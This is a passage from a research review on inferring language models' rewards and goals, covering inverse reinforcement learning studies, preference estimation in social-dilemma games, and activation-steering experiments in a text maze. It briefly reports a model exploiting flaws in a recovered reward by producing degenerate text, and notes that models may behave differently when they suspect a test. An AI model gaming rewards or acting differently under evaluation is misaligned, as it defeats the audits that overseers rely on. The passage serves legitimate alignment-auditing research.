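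Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning lead to heads and half to tails, and at the end of each the model gives its preferred action a probability of 92%. Overall, the model shows heads half the time, but an observer who read the probabilities at the end of a single chain would find a log-ratio of 2.4 in favour of either heads or tails. To measure the real mix, the observer has to count the actions in many complete answers, which brings back the sampling error. Changing T also affects the reasoning, so rescaling the log-ratios no longer corrects for the change.

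### Rewards recovered from language models' text

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning for language models aims to train models rather than to infer their objectives. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, mainly survey how to learn a reward from human data in order to train a model with it. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The transitions are known exactly, and only the reward is missing.

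A few researchers start from a trained model and try to recover the reward behind it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference-policy correction and needs only samples of text, not probabilities. A neural network sees one response from the trained model and four from the original model, all to the same prompt, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The relative chance that a response is the trained model's is μ/μ₀, which is proportional to exp(r/τ). The network's scores therefore estimate r/τ, up to a constant for each prompt.

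Beigi and colleagues tested how well rewards can be recovered from a trained language model, using Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. The rank correlations between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also retrained the original model with each recovered reward and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the models trained on the true rewards. The retrained models won 48% of these comparisons on average, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. A model that had only imitated the trained model's responses won 38.5% of its comparisons.

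Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, and say they don't need the exact one used in training. Their retraining test is a good check on an explanatory reward but weaker evidence for a predictive one, because any other reward that produced the same responses would also pass.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, looked for rewards that score a trained model's text above the original model's by a margin. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. However, the main experiment appears to have used sentences labelled non-toxic and toxic instead of text from the trained and original models. If so, these figures show that the rewards can detect toxicity, but not that the method can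 discover a model's objective from its behaviour.

The fitting process also produced a different reward at each of its 60 stages. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. But an auditor who wants to know which reward the developers used faces the familiar problem of a large feasible set.

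Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They also compare text from before and after training, adding the data in five batches. A model retrained with the average reward after the first batch learned to exploit the reward's flaws, avoiding toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text that strayed from the topic. With the rewards from later batches, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the text stayed coherent.

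The estimated distribution became much narrower with each batch, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that fewer rewards remain possible. But their approximation treats the weights on different features as independent. If two features always rise and fall together, the data can determine only the sum of their weights, yet the estimated uncertainty about each weight would keep shrinking as if the other were known. A narrow distribution therefore doesn't show that the reward is identified. The retraining test is better evidence that the later rewards are useful.

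They also found that uncertainty about a text's reward rises with its distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. High uncertainty is therefore a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar, but a linear reward model would show this pattern almost automatically.

None of these three studies uses competitive play. The model writes one response to each prompt, so there is no opponent and no interaction part to infer.

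### Preferences inferred from social dilemmas

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) come closer to the problem in this field in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They observed three open-weight models playing games about contributing to a public good, avoiding a shared loss and managing a common resource. The two players' interests partly overlap, so the games are not purely competitive. The other player is a program whose rule appears in the prompt, so the language model doesn't have to guess what it will do.

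Abels and colleagues assume that a model's reward depends on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They fix the overall size of the weights on these terms, much as Virk and colleagues fix the length of θ. They estimate the weights along with the model's noise and how far ahead it plans, and allow for a tendency to repeat actions and for occasional random choices. They distinguish this noise from the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 throughout, but the estimated noise still includes the temperature's effect.

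The models first took standard tests of economic preferences, made up of separate, non-strategic choices. All three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tests, but the weight they gave it in all three games was close to zero. In the final round of each game, they earned more for themselves than the test results predicted. The preferences that explain the models' choices in the tests therefore don't predict how they play the games.

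The models of behaviour that Abels and colleagues fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others. This is the most direct evidence here that a recovered reward can be predictive, although they carried over the estimated noise and planning habits along with the reward weights.

The models were also instructed to have particular priorities. The recovered weights broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. But models told to care only about the environment received an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about a shared loss, 0.88 in the public-good game and 0.42 in the common-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the last game, or the assumed model of behaviour may have fitted that game less well. For example, the assumed model has no reference policy, so a habit of choosing certain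 numbers could distort the weights. Models may also play differently if they suspect a test, in which case the recovered weights would describe only their behaviour under test.

Studies that fitted QRE to language models' play in competitive games assumed the payoffs were known and estimated only the noise. None of the work described here recovers a language model's unknown rewards from competitive play.

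### Looking for a goal inside the model

Okcu and colleagues compared a model's behaviour with its internal activity. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, navigate a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. They assumed that the value of each position was a weighted sum of the model's activations there, and chose the weights that best explained its moves under the logit formula.

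The fitted reward predicted 29% of moves at positions held back for testing when it used activations from before the reasoning, and 45% when it used activations from after the reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues call the result an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function. Its features come from inside the model, but its weights come from fitting behaviour, so it is still an explanatory reward.

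A represented goal has to influence what the model does, so the researchers tested for influence by editing the model's activations. They could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move from activations near the end of its reasoning. But pushing those activations towards a chosen move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time.

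Changing the reasoning text worked much better. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice usually switched its move, even in most cases where it had given the eventual move a probability of at least 95%. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then tried to go that way, so a model doesn't always act on information it has.

These experiments cover one model in one maze, and other edits might work better. A reward recovered from play could also suggest what to look for in an agent's activations. If the agent's play in the coin game fits a reward for matching, researchers could search for a signal of whether the coins match. They could then reverse that signal and test whether the agent begins to favour mismatches, including against opponents it has not played.
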